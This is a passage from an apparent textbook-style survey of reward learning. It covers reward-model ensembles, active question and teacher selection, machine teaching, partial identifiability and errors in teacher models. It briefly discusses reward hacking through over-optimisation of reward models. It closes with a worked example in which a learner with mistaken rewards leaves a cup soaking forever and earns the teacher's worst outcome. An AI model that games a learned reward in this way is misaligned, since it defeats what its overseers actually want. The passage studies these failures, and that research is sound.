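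Selecting from 16 attempts puts mild pressure on a reward model. Over-optimisation occurs when a stronger search finds answers that score well only because the model is wrong about them. Even with 16 attempts, if all are equally good and the errors in their scores are normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, the winner's score is too high by 0.18 on average. Averaging five models with independent errors reduces this to 0.08. But if the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, because the models share training data and most of their network, it falls only to 0.16. Qiao and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, *Helping or herding? Reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking*. If every model in an ensemble has learned to prefer long answers, their average will also overrate a long, wrong answer.

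| Method | What it keeps | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood or posterior peak | One reward function | One fit | Gives the same estimate for weak and strong evidence |
| Laplace | The peak and its curvature | One fit and the inverse of an $N \times N$ matrix | Ignores skew and any other peak |
| AVRIL and MAVRL | A mean and variance for each reward, with one set of Q-values | One training run | Spread depends on hand-set weights, and errors have no correlations |
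| QVIRL | A joint normal distribution over Q-values, and rewards derived from it | One training run with covariances | Less accurate in the tails |
| Ensemble | A handful of reward functions | One fit per model, or several small networks on a shared one | Shared errors look like certainty |

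## Choosing which question to ask and which teacher to ask

So far the learner has mostly taken whatever feedback came. If it can ask questions, it should use the teacher's time on the questions whose answers it expects to help most. It can estimate this before asking, because its posterior and the teacher model together give the probability of each possible answer.

### Information gain and value of information

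Entropy measures uncertainty. If the possibilities have probabilities $p_i$, it is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ bits, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit and a certainty has none. The expected information gain of a question $q$ is the amount by which the answer $a$ will reduce the entropy of the learner's beliefs about $R$, on average:

$$\mathrm{IG}(q) = H(R) - \sum_a P(a \mid q)\, H(R \mid a, q) = H(a \mid q) - \mathbb{E}_R\left[H(a \mid R, q)\right].$$

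The right-hand form is easier to compute because it needs only the entropy of the answer. It equals the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the reward function, because the teacher answers partly at random.

The value of information is the expected improvement in the learner's decision:

$$\mathrm{VOI}(q) = \sum_a P(a \mid q)\, \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[V^\pi \mid a, q\right] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[V^\pi\right].$$

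*Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) uses this rule to choose questions for a recommender system. A question's value is never negative, because the learner can always ignore the answer. In the earlier example, a truthful answer about the sink raised the robot's expected total from 0.475 to 0.69, so that question was worth about 0.21.

After hearing once, with $\beta = 2$, that the cup is better on the table than on the floor, the learner still gives a probability of 0.5 to the teacher being indifferent. If it asks again, it expects "table" with probability 0.645, so the entropy of the answer is 0.9384 bits. The answer has an entropy of 0.53 bits if the teacher has a preference and 1 bit if the teacher is indifferent, which averages to 0.7635 bits. The information gain is the difference, 0.175 bits.

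If the learner instead asks whether the sink is better than the table, it expects "sink" with probability 0.427, and the entropy of the answer is 0.9848 bits. The teacher is again indifferent with probability 0.5, so the amount to subtract is the same and the gain is 0.221 bits. This question is better because its answer is harder for the learner to predict.

| Question | Information gain (bits) | Value of information |
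|---|---|---|
| Table or floor, again | 0.175 | 0 |
| Sink or table | 0.221 | 0.085 |
| Sink or floor | 0.221 | 0.009 |

The last column uses the cluttered table and $\gamma = 0.95$. The robot's best option is currently the table, with an expected total of 0.620. If the teacher prefers the sink to the table, the robot will go to the sink and expect 0.652. If the teacher prefers the table, the robot will go there and expect 0.744. The average is 0.705, an improvement of 0.085. Asking about the table and the floor again has no value, because even a contradictory answer would only return both to a mean reward of 0.5, giving the robot no reason to leave the table. The question about the sink and the floor provides as many bits as the one about the sink and the table but only a tenth of the value, because it is less directly relevant to where the robot should put the cup.

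Value of information suits a learner with one known task, but information gain makes more sense if the learner will later use the reward function in kitchens nobody has described yet. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) considers both measures and notes that a learner can also use value of information to decide when to stop, which is when no question's value exceeds the burden of asking it. The learner can make this comparison because value of information is in the same units as the reward.

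But both formulas account for only the next question. *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2012) warns that such a rule can miss two questions that are valuable only together. In the cup example, asking about the table and the floor once more is worth nothing, but asking twice more is worth 0.034, because two answers of "floor" would lead the robot to drop the cup there. Planning whole sequences of questions avoids this mistake but takes much more computation.

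### Questions that people can answer

An older rule, volume removal, picks the question whose answer the learner is least able to predict. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, point out that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score under this rule. The learner can't predict the answer to "in the sink or in the sink?" but learns nothing from it. In less extreme cases, the rule picks questions that people find very hard to answer. If a robot knows only that its speed should be between 0 and 10 metres per second, it asks whether the teacher prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

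Information gain avoids this by subtracting the teacher's own uncertainty. A question scores well if the learner can't predict the answer but the teacher can give it confidently. Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules with 15 people on two simulated tasks (driving a car and tossing objects into baskets) and 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order. They rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. The samples are small, but the result agrees with the researchers' simulations, where information gain also led to faster learning.

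The learner subtracts a penalty from each question's information gain and stops when the result is not positive for any question. The paper presents this as the optimal stopping rule, but its proof treats the later questions as fixed in advance. A learner that waits for the first answer before choosing its next question can gain more information from the two questions than the proof allows, so the rule may stop too early.

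A learner that can decide where the teacher starts can also choose demonstrations by information gain. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests this on random grids, with up to 30 demonstrations of five steps each. A learner using QVIRL's approximate posterior did almost as well as one using ValueWalk's samples, while one using AVRIL's posterior stopped improving after about ten demonstrations. The spread of the posterior determines which demonstration the learner requests, so errors in the spread matter more here than for a learner that only plans with the mean.

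### A closed form for comparisons

When the learner's decision is simply to pick the state with the highest mean reward, the value of information is called the knowledge gradient. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, study it for probit comparisons, with normally distributed beliefs about the rewards. For a question about states $x_1$ and $x_2$, it is

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2)\, \max_x \mathbb{E}\left[R(x) \mid x_1 \succ x_2\right] + P(x_2 \succ x_1)\, \max_x \mathbb{E}\left[R(x) \mid x_2 \succ x_1\right] - \max_x \mathbb{E}\left[R(x)\right].$$

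The look-ahead posterior, what the learner would believe after hearing the answer, seemed difficult to work with because it isn't a normal distribution, and researchers had assumed that they had to approximate its mean. Earlier work replaced the whole expression with $\mathbb{E}[\max(R(x_1), R(x_2))]$, the expected utility of the best option (EUBO), which amounts to assuming that the teacher will not make a mistake.

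The mean has a simple formula, though, for the reason that made the skew-normal posterior exact: an answer reveals only that a noisy difference in reward is positive. The look-ahead mean is therefore the mean of one normal variable given that another, correlated with it, is positive, and statisticians have long known this:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x) \mid x_1 \succ x_2\right] = \mu(x) + \frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left[R(x),\, R(x_1) - R(x_2)\right]}{v}, \qquad t = \frac{\mu(x_1) - \mu(x_2)}{v},$$

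where $\mu$ is the current mean and $v^2 = \mathrm{Var}[R(x_1) - R(x_2)] + 1$. Since a comparison has only two possible answers, averaging over them is easy as well. The learner still has to search for the best pair to ask about and the best state after each answer, but it can do these searches together.

With the same priors as before for the sink, the table and the drying rack, the winner of a comparison between the sink and the table will have a mean reward of 0.46. The best mean is currently zero, so the question is worth 0.46. Comparing the sink with the rack is worth only 0.13, because their rewards are probably close and the answer would be mostly noise. EUBO is not a lower bound on the knowledge gradient in general, although Wu and Gardner describe it as one. If the sink and the table are the only two states, EUBO is 0.56, which is above the exact value of 0.46.

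They tested the formula on six standard functions of two to seven variables, with 20 runs per method and 100 questions per run after a few initial ones. They set the noise so that the simulated teacher was wrong about 10% or 30% of the time when comparing states from the best 1%. With the lower noise, the exact knowledge gradient beat EUBO, random questions and a rule designed for direct measurements on every function but one. With the higher noise, it again beat nearly all of them. On a two-variable function with an infallible teacher, EUBO finished slightly closer to the maximum (0.0182 below it, compared with 0.0191 for the knowledge gradient). The knowledge gradient was still calculated for a noisy teacher, which steered it away from comparing states that were close together.

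Only the last step is exact, because the learner's current beliefs come from a normal approximation fitted by variational inference. Wu and Gardner leave it to future work to combine their formula with the exact skew-normal posterior.

### Which teacher to ask

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that when a learner has several teachers, asking the most reliable one is often the wrong choice. In their model, all the teachers share one reward function, a weighted sum of features, and answer comparisons according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Each teacher has a different reliability $\beta$, which the learner knows. For each question, the learner calculates how far, on average, its beliefs would be from the true weights after each teacher's answer, and asks the teacher for whom this distance is smallest.

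A less rational teacher can be more informative because how often it makes mistakes depends on the size of the difference in reward. Suppose the learner is sure that the sink is better than the table, but not whether it is better by 0.2 or by 1. A teacher with $\beta = 20$ names the sink at least 98% of the time in both cases. A teacher with $\beta = 2$ names it 60% of the time if the difference is 0.2 and 88% of the time if it is 1. If the learner considers the two cases equally likely, one answer gives it 0.009 bits of information from the teacher with $\beta = 20$ and 0.078 bits from the teacher with $\beta = 2$.

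If the learner doesn't yet know which option is better, it should ask the careful teacher. When the difference is equally likely to be +1 or −1, an answer from the teacher with $\beta = 20$ gives almost one bit of information, and an answer from the teacher with $\beta = 2$ gives 0.47 bits.

Barnett and colleagues found the same pattern numerically for normally distributed beliefs. A high $\beta$ is best when the beliefs are broad or centred on zero, and a lower $\beta$ is best when they are narrow and clearly to one side of zero. They prove that the posterior converges to the true weights when random questions are put to teachers whose $\beta$ is positive and finite, but they do not prove the pattern in the best $\beta$.

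Their experiment used 21 simulated teachers, with $\beta$ between 0 and 4, who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered for vegans. In runs of 100 questions, repeated with 100 sets of true weights, the learner that chose its teachers had a lower error than learners that always asked the most rational teacher or one with $\beta = 1$, or that picked teachers at random. On average, it chose less rational teachers as it became more certain.

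This depends heavily on knowing $\beta$. If the learner overestimates a teacher's $\beta$, it will attribute careless answers to a small difference in reward. A real teacher's mistakes may also come from fatigue or a misread question, in which case they carry no information about the reward.

In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) add a penalty for asking each teacher and let the learner decide at every step whether to ask or to act. They treat Barnett and colleagues' rule as a one-step approximation to this problem and plan several steps ahead with a tree search. In a simulated task of recommending research papers, their learner did better than learners that asked questions only during a fixed period. It also did better when it could pick a specific teacher than when it could only decide to ask. For language models, *Dual Active Learning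 for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) selects the conversations and the teachers together, and reports more accurate rewards than methods that select only one of the two. In its teacher model, a person can be reliable on some subjects and unreliable on others.

### When the teacher chooses the examples

A teacher who knows the reward function can choose better examples than the learner could request. Suppose the teacher never errs and likes the table best, the sink less and the floor least. Two comparisons, "table over sink" and "sink over floor", establish the whole order. A learner choosing its own questions may need a third, because there are six possible orders and two answers can distinguish only four. With twenty states, the teacher needs 19 comparisons, while the learner may need 62 or more.

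Research on machine teaching looks for the smallest set of examples that leads a given learner to the right conclusion. Brown and Niekum applied this idea to demonstrations in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). If the teacher is infallible, each demonstrated action puts linear constraints on the reward weights. Their method repeatedly picks the demonstration that adds the most new constraints until all are covered. They state that this comes within a factor of $1 - 1/e$ (about 0.63) of the smallest number of demonstrations, but that factor applies to how many constraints a fixed number of demonstrations can cover. The usual guarantee on the number of demonstrations needed to cover every constraint is a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints.

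In July 2026, Larian and colleagues extended this to several environments and to feedback given as comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. A single environment may not reveal all of the teacher's preferences. For example, no example from a kitchen without a drying rack can show what the teacher thinks of racks. Their method, HSCOT, therefore selects environments first, each time adding the one that offers the most new constraints. It then selects feedback within those environments in the same way.

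Some kinds of feedback convey more per example than others. With five examples in one small grid, demonstrations narrowed down the reward weights the most, because each one shows that the teacher prefers it to many alternatives. With unlimited examples, comparisons narrowed them down the most, because they can also rank two bad courses of events, which demonstrations from a teacher who always acts well never do.

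The main experiment used 50 six-by-six grids and 50 small mazes with lava. In each set, all the environments shared the same reward weights, and the researchers kept ten for testing. They compared HSCOT with a teacher who gave the same number of examples at random, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. The learner was a standard non-Bayesian one that fits a single reward function. After HSCOT's teaching, it acted optimally in the unseen grids with every kind of feedback and almost optimally in the unseen mazes. After random teaching, it did worse throughout. HSCOT also drew on fewer environments:

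| Feedback | Grids, HSCOT | Grids, random | Mazes, HSCOT | Mazes, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

When the examples were random, the learner in the mazes learned more from emergency stops than from comparisons. The stops mostly came just before the robot entered the lava, while two random paths rarely differed in whether they touched it. Feedback that is weak in theory can therefore work well if it comes at the right moments.

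Random teaching is a weak baseline, and Larian and colleagues didn't compare HSCOT with a learner that chooses its own questions. HSCOT also requires a teacher who never errs, knows the exact reward weights and can compute the consequences of every action in every training environment. Such a teacher could give the learner the weights directly. The experiments therefore show how few examples could be enough. A person who teaches by intuition will need more, unless the learner can correctly account for the teacher having chosen the examples to be instructive.

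## What feedback leaves open, and what a wrong model of the teacher does

Even a learner with the right teacher model and unlimited feedback may never learn the reward function. In the cup example, a teacher who compares the end states two at a time picks each option half the time whether all three are worth 1 or all three are worth 0. The candidates (1,1,1) and (0,0,0) therefore stay equally probable, even after a million comparisons.

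A reward function is partially identifiable if unlimited data would narrow down the candidates but still leave more than one. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out how far each kind of feedback narrows them down. They group together reward functions that predict exactly the same feedback. With enough data the learner finds the right group, but the relative odds of the reward functions within it stay the same as in the prior.

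### Changes that the feedback cannot reveal

The simplest such change is to rescale every reward. If every reward doubles, a teacher who never errs gives the same answers, but one who follows the logistic model makes fewer mistakes. The learner can therefore infer the size of a reward difference from the rate of mistakes, as it could when it chose between teachers. This makes noisy comparisons more informative than error-free ones if the learner has unlimited data and exactly the right noise model.

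Potential shaping is a less obvious change. It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, and replaces the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a trajectory, each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once with the same discount, so the two terms cancel. If the trajectory never ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, so the returns of all trajectories from the same starting state shift by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

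Adding a constant to every reward is a special case. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a potential of −20 in every state adds $(0.95 - 1) \times (-20) = 1$ at every step. This works only if the process never ends, because a final state must have a potential of zero. In the cup example, the episode ends when the cup comes to rest. If every state's reward were 1 higher and the robot could wait, its best choice would be to hold the cup forever.

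Demonstrations also leave open how the reward divides among the possible results of an action. A teacher who stands at the cluttered table with a cup reveals only how the two actions compare, and this depends on one number:

$$0.855\,R(T) + 0.095\,R(F) - 0.9025\,R(S).$$

One teacher assigns 1 to the table and the sink and 0 to the floor. Another assigns 1 to the sink and 0.9 to both the table and the floor. The number is −0.0475 for both teachers, so with $\beta = 10$ each carries the cup to the sink with probability 0.62. The learner therefore cannot work out whether the teacher minds broken cups, however many demonstrations from this table it sees.

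With unlimited feedback from a teacher who fits the model, the following stays open, apart from the rewards of events that can't happen:

| Feedback | What the learner cannot find out |
|---|---|
| Exact totals for whole courses of events | Shaping, if the potential is zero in every starting state |
| Logistic comparisons of whole courses | Shaping, if the potential is the same in every starting state |
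| Logistic comparisons of fragments of any length | Nothing |
| Error-free choices between gambles on whole courses | Scale, and shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Demonstrations under the exponential formula | Any shaping, and the division of reward among possible next states |
| Demonstrations that include every best action and no others | Any change that keeps the same actions best |

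The third row is consistent with the opening example because the teacher compares different things in each. A fragment may contain no steps, in which case its total is zero. If the teacher can choose between "nothing has happened yet" and "the cup arrives on the table", with $\beta = 2$ the teacher picks the second 88% of the time if the table is worth 1 and 50% if it is worth 0. Comparisons among the three end states never include an option whose value is fixed at zero.

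In the last row, the teacher must sometimes take each of the best actions. Without this requirement, a reward function that is zero everywhere would explain any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two kinds of feedback leaves less ambiguity than either alone if each can settle something that the other can't. In the kitchen, comparisons of the end states reveal the differences between the three rewards but not their common level. One kind of demonstration can supply the level, because the sink is a step further away than the table. Under (1,1,1), the table is worth 0.95 and the sink 0.9025 once somebody has cleared the clutter, so with $\beta = 10$ the teacher uses the table 62% of the time, compared with half the time under (0,0,0).

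### When the ambiguity matters

The learner doesn't need to know the exact reward function if every candidate left in the group leads to the same behaviour. In most rows of the table, the remaining ambiguity is harmless for a learner that wants an optimal policy in the environment where it collected the feedback.

Skalse and colleagues note an exception for error-free comparisons in environments where chance plays a part. Suppose the robot knows only that the teacher likes the cup on the table best, in the sink less and on the floor least. If the rewards are 1, 0.99 and 0, the robot should carry the cup to the sink, because the expected reward is 0.89, compared with 0.855 for the cluttered table. If the sink's reward is 0.1, the robot should choose the table. The order of the rewards is the same in both cases, so only a question about gambles could tell the robot which case applies.

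Ambiguity about the teacher's reward function that was harmless can lead to mistakes when the transition probabilities change. The two teachers who differ about broken cups both want the robot to walk to the sink while the table is cluttered. Once the table is clear, using it is worth 0.95 under the first teacher's reward function, so the robot should use it. Under the second teacher's, using the table is worth 0.855, which is less than the sink's 0.9025. A learner that had inferred the wrong one of these reward functions would act correctly until the table was cleared.

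Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that may depend on the next state. Suppose a learner's feedback leaves open how reward divides among next states, and an action's transition probabilities then change. For any number one picks, some reward function fits all the old feedback and makes that number the action's expected immediate reward under the new probabilities. For putting the cup down, the old feedback fixes only that $0.9x + 0.1y = 0.9$, where $x$ is the reward when the cup lands on the table and $y$ is the reward when it falls. The values $x = -5$ and $y = 54$ satisfy this equation, and they make the action worth −5 on a clear table.

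They say that this freedom disappears when the reward depends only on states, and that demonstrations then reveal as much as logistic comparisons of whole courses. The cup example shows that this claim is too strong. Its rewards depend only on states, yet the demonstrations can't separate the table's reward from the floor's, because the teacher makes no further choices after the cup comes to rest. Comparisons of whole courses would separate them. A prior that makes a reward of 54 implausible would limit the damage, but that information comes from the designer, not the feedback. Demonstrations in several kitchens with different amounts of clutter would help more.

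### Preferences and mistakes together

All these results assume that the learner knows how the teacher errs. In an essay in the AI Alignment Forum's series on value learning, Christiano argues that without this knowledge the problem stays hard even if everything else is easy. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem and considers it wide open.

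A learner that only has to perform as well as an expert needs only the table, where it can look up what the expert would do. To do better than the expert, it needs a model of the expert's mistakes, so that it knows which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to treat as mistakes. The usual way to improve a model is to make its predictions more accurate, but the table already predicts the expert's behaviour perfectly, so the learner can't use accuracy to decide which of two models of the mistakes is right.

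Christiano adds that people aren't simply rational agents plus noise, and that a description of how they depart from rationality is unlikely to be simpler than a full description of their behaviour. He accepts that a simple error model works well enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another. He doubts it works for tasks such as designing a city, where people's choices are a much poorer guide to what they want. He supports the general approach and doesn't claim to have proved that this gap in it can't be filled.

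Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove theorems about a similar problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which converts any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's rationality and biases. The learner knows the person's policy $\pi$ exactly and looks for pairs with $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs $\pi$.

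If the teacher carries the cup to the sink, the learner can explain this in several ways:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Chooses well | The teacher wants the cup in the sink |
| Ignores the reward and walks to the sink | Everything is worth zero |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Each thing the teacher does is worth 1 for its own sake |
| Chooses as badly as possible | The teacher wants the cup anywhere but in the sink |

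Every pair of a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ has a reversed counterpart like the last explanation. If $-p$ is the planner that treats each reward function as its negative, then $-p$ with reward $-R$ produces the same policy as $p$ with $R$. The teacher's statements can't rule out the reversed explanation, because what the teacher says is also part of the policy. Under the reversed explanation, a teacher who hates cups in the sink will ask for them to be put there.

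A small change to its teacher model can leave a Bayesian learner unable to tell which of two options is better. Suppose it starts with the eight candidates at equal probability, but gives even odds to $\beta = 2$ and $\beta = -2$, where a negative $\beta$ means that the teacher tends to pick the worse option. The teacher then picks the table over the floor ten times in a row. The learner becomes 99% sure that the teacher isn't indifferent, but it still gives even odds to the table being better and to the floor being better. The formulas in the earlier sections avoid this problem because they all assume a positive $\beta$, which no feedback could have established.

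A preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward function. Given a program that outputs a pair that fits, a short addition can compute $\pi$ by applying the planner to the reward function. Another short addition turns $\pi$ into the second or third explanation in the table. These explanations are therefore never much longer than the shortest one that fits.

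Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than these. Their reasons are that human biases are detailed and irregular, that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that centuries of work on rationality have produced no simple recipe. But even if the conjecture is false, the reversed pair causes trouble because it is about as simple as the sensible one. Their lengths can differ by up to a constant number of bits, and each extra bit halves the prior probability, so in principle a few bits could strongly favour one of the two. Which one is shorter depends on the programming language, and the theorem does not guarantee that the shorter one is right.

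Two physical theories that always predict the same observations also keep the same relative probability forever. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay that discusses the theorem, points out that this doesn't matter in practice in physics, because either theory can be used to make predictions. It does matter for a learner that acts on its conclusions, because maximizing $R$ and maximizing $-R$ require opposite actions. Armstrong and Mindermann also quote an earlier worst-case result that if the learner can't rule out any reward function, then for whatever policy it follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

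### Modelling the mistakes

People infer each other's preferences and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or mistake, and that a learner needs some too. One way to supply them is for the designer to list specific biases and for the learner to infer their strength along with the rewards, as it did with $\beta$.

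Steinhardt and Evans give an example in an essay from the same series as Christiano's. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. Doing the work gives her a reward of −1, completing the task gives her an unknown reward $R$, and each day of delay carries a tiny penalty. If she were fully rational, she would do the task on the first day or not at all.

One learner assumes that Alice is rational apart from random errors of unknown size. After watching her put off a task for six days, it is very confident that the task matters less to her than the effort. When she finally does it, this learner attributes the whole sequence to random error, and its estimate of $R$ returns almost to where it began. A second learner also allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which delay reduces the weight of a reward or cost steeply at first and then more slowly. This learner never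 becomes confident that Alice doesn't care about the task.

Hyperbolic discounting explains her behaviour because each day it makes working tomorrow look better than working today. Suppose, for illustration, that Alice divides the value of anything $t$ days away by $1 + t$, the reward comes the day after she does the work, and $R = 2.4$. Working today is worth $-1 + 2.4/2 = 0.2$ to her, and working tomorrow is worth $-1/2 + 2.4/3 = 0.3$. She therefore waits, and the next day the calculation is the same. On the last day she would get nothing by waiting, so she works. A learner without this bias on its list would treat her eight days of waiting as evidence against the goal, even though the reward is worth more than twice the effort.

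The method has to assume that the designer has listed roughly the right biases. Steinhardt and Evans give cases that this list wouldn't cover. Someone who walks to a café that has already closed may seem to enjoy walks, and someone who keeps forgetting passwords may seem to enjoy resetting them. If the learner wrongly thinks a person could have done something, it may infer that the person strongly wanted not to do it.

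The designer must also decide what to count as a bias. Alice's delay could be a mistake that she regrets, or she could value today's rest more than next week's result. Both explanations predict the same nine days of behaviour, but they call for different help. The joint model treats the delay as a mistake because the designer put the discounting in the planner and not in the reward. The method replaces the assumption that people are rational with a weaker one, which is an improvement if the weaker one is true. But it doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, who asked what a learner can find out without any such assumption.

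### Small errors in the teacher model

When the teacher model is false, the learner's problem is one of misspecification, and more data will make it more confident without making it right. How wrong it ends up depends on where the error is. Suppose the learner uses the logistic model with $\beta = 1$, but the teacher also presses the wrong key one time in a hundred. If the teacher picks $A$ over $B$ with probability $p$, the learner eventually settles on

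$$R(A) - R(B) = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

| True difference | Share of answers for $A$ without slips | With slips | Difference the learner infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.620 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.726 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 4.4 |
| 12 | 0.99999 | 0.990 | 4.6 |

The slips change no probability by more than 0.01. Where the options are close, the inferred difference is almost right. Where one option is much better, the error can be arbitrarily large, because the learner can never infer a difference above 4.6, however large the true one is. The opposite mistake, assuming slips of one in a hundred when the teacher makes none, is worse. If $A$ is much better, the learner will see $A$ win more often than its model predicts for any finite difference, and its estimate will keep growing, limited only by its prior.

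This affects what the robot does even though it ranks the options correctly. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the table is better than the sink by 0.5 and better than the floor by 6. If using the table carries a one-in-ten chance of a fall, the expected loss is 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 lost by using the sink, so the robot should use the sink. With the inferred differences, the expected loss from a fall appears to be 0.44 and the loss from using the sink 0.49, so the robot uses the table.

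Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found a similar mix of good and bad cases for human models in general. One can deliberately construct small errors in the model that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but under further assumptions the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. In the table above, the condition for the good case is that the teacher's choices are not close to certain. That suggests asking about options that are fairly close in value, which is in tension with the advice to ask questions that people find easy.

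Long-term plans can also mislead the learner. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. The explanation that the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 days correctly, while one that identifies the goal but makes small errors about how the work leads to it may get two or three days wrong. A learner that chooses between them by predictive accuracy will pick the first, which is badly wrong about what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a real person's way of working would reveal the goal. They find it reasonable but not decisive, because simple models without the right mechanism have sometimes predicted better than complex models that include it.

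### Literal and teaching humans

The learner can also be wrong about whether the teacher is trying to teach. A literal human does the task as they would if nobody were watching, while a teaching human picks the demonstration most informative to the learner.

Suppose the teacher is either Ann, who accepts the cup only in the sink, or Ben, who is just as happy with it on the table. The learner initially considers them equally likely. In the first kitchen, the table is clear and as close as the sink. Ann uses the sink. If Ben is literal, he chooses the sink or the table with equal probability, but if he is teaching, he uses the table to show that tables are fine. After seeing the cup go into the sink, the learner therefore assigns Ann a probability of 2/3 if it assumes a literal teacher, and 1 if it assumes one who is teaching.

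The robot then works alone in a kitchen where the sink is far away. Taking the cup there is worth 0.6 to either teacher, and using the table is worth 1 to Ben and nothing to Ann. The robot may also ask first, at a cost of 0.1. After seeing the sink, the literal reading leads it to ask and the teaching reading sends it straight to the sink. On average over Ann and Ben, the results are:

| | Robot assumes a literal human | Robot assumes a teaching human |
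|---|---|---|
| The human is literal | 0.725 | 0.70 |
| The human is teaching | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The result is worst when the learner reads a literal human as a teacher, and this holds beyond the example. By definition, no other reading does better with a literal human than the literal one. A teaching human chooses demonstrations that help a literal reader at least as much as a literal human's would. The literal reading therefore has the better worst case whenever the human and the learner want the same outcome. Milli and Dragan (2019) proved this and concluded that the literal reading is more robust.

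The reading with the better worst case can still do worse on average. In this kitchen, the teaching reading gains 0.05 when it is right and loses 0.025 when it is wrong, so it does better on average if the probability that the human is teaching is above one third. An unsure learner can assign probabilities to both models, as it did with $\beta$, and ask more often when the models give different answers.

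### Means that the learner takes for ends

People who judge a situation often judge what it will lead to. A learner that treats these judgments as rewards can learn the policy the teacher would rate worst. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove this for an environment with three states in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*.

Their example fits a robot that washes dishes. In the first state there is nothing to wash, and the reward is 0. If the robot looks for dirty cups, it finds one with probability 0.1 at each step and leaves it to soak. The reward is −1 while the cup soaks, because it is in the way. The robot can let it soak for another step or wash it, and the reward is 25 when the clean cup is on the shelf. The robot then returns to the first state. The teacher cares about the long-run average reward per step, without discounting.

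The best policy is to look for cups and wash each one immediately. A round takes 12 steps on average (ten to find a cup, one with it soaking, one with it clean) and yields a total reward of 24, or 2 per step. The worst policy is to let a cup soak forever, which averages −1 per step.

The relative value of a state is how much more future reward follows from it than from the first state, after subtracting the average of 2 per step. A clean cup has a value of $25 - 2 = 23$. A soaking cup brings −1 and then 25 over two steps, so its value is $24 - 4 = 20$. Soaking is unpleasant in itself, but its value is nearly as high as that of a clean cup.

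Now the teacher compares pairs of one-step clips that start from the same state. The teacher judges each clip by the value of the state it ends in, as a person might who thinks "good, that cup is on its way". The choices follow the logistic model with $\beta = 1$, with these values in place of rewards.

The learner assumes that the rewards themselves determine the teacher's comparisons. With unlimited comparisons that link all the states, it fits the data perfectly by setting its rewards equal to the values, up to a constant. (This result depends on including the reward of a clip's last state, which the proof does but the paper's general formula for the learner does not.) The learner therefore assigns the three states rewards of 0, 20 and 23. With these rewards, washing every cup would earn about 3.6 per step, while leaving a cup to soak would earn 20. The robot therefore lets the cup soak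 forever, and the teacher gets −1.

This happens whenever the clean cup's reward is above a modest threshold (1.12 if cups turn up with probability 0.1). A much weaker confusion can have the same effect. Suppose the learner's rewards are a mixture, with weight $1 - \kappa$ on the true rewards and $\kappa$ on the values. With the numbers above, the robot stops washing once $\kappa$ exceeds 0.155. If cups turn up one step in a hundred and a clean one is worth 2,500, it stops once $\kappa$ exceeds 0.011. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed positive $\kappa$, the robot ends up with the worst policy if the rewarding state is rare and valuable enough.

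They attribute the failure to two features of the environment. The state with the high reward is hard to visit often, and a state with high value but a reward well below average is easy to stay in. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and a general version is still to come. The theorem also assumes that the teacher knows the values exactly and that the learner finds the best policy for its mistaken rewards.

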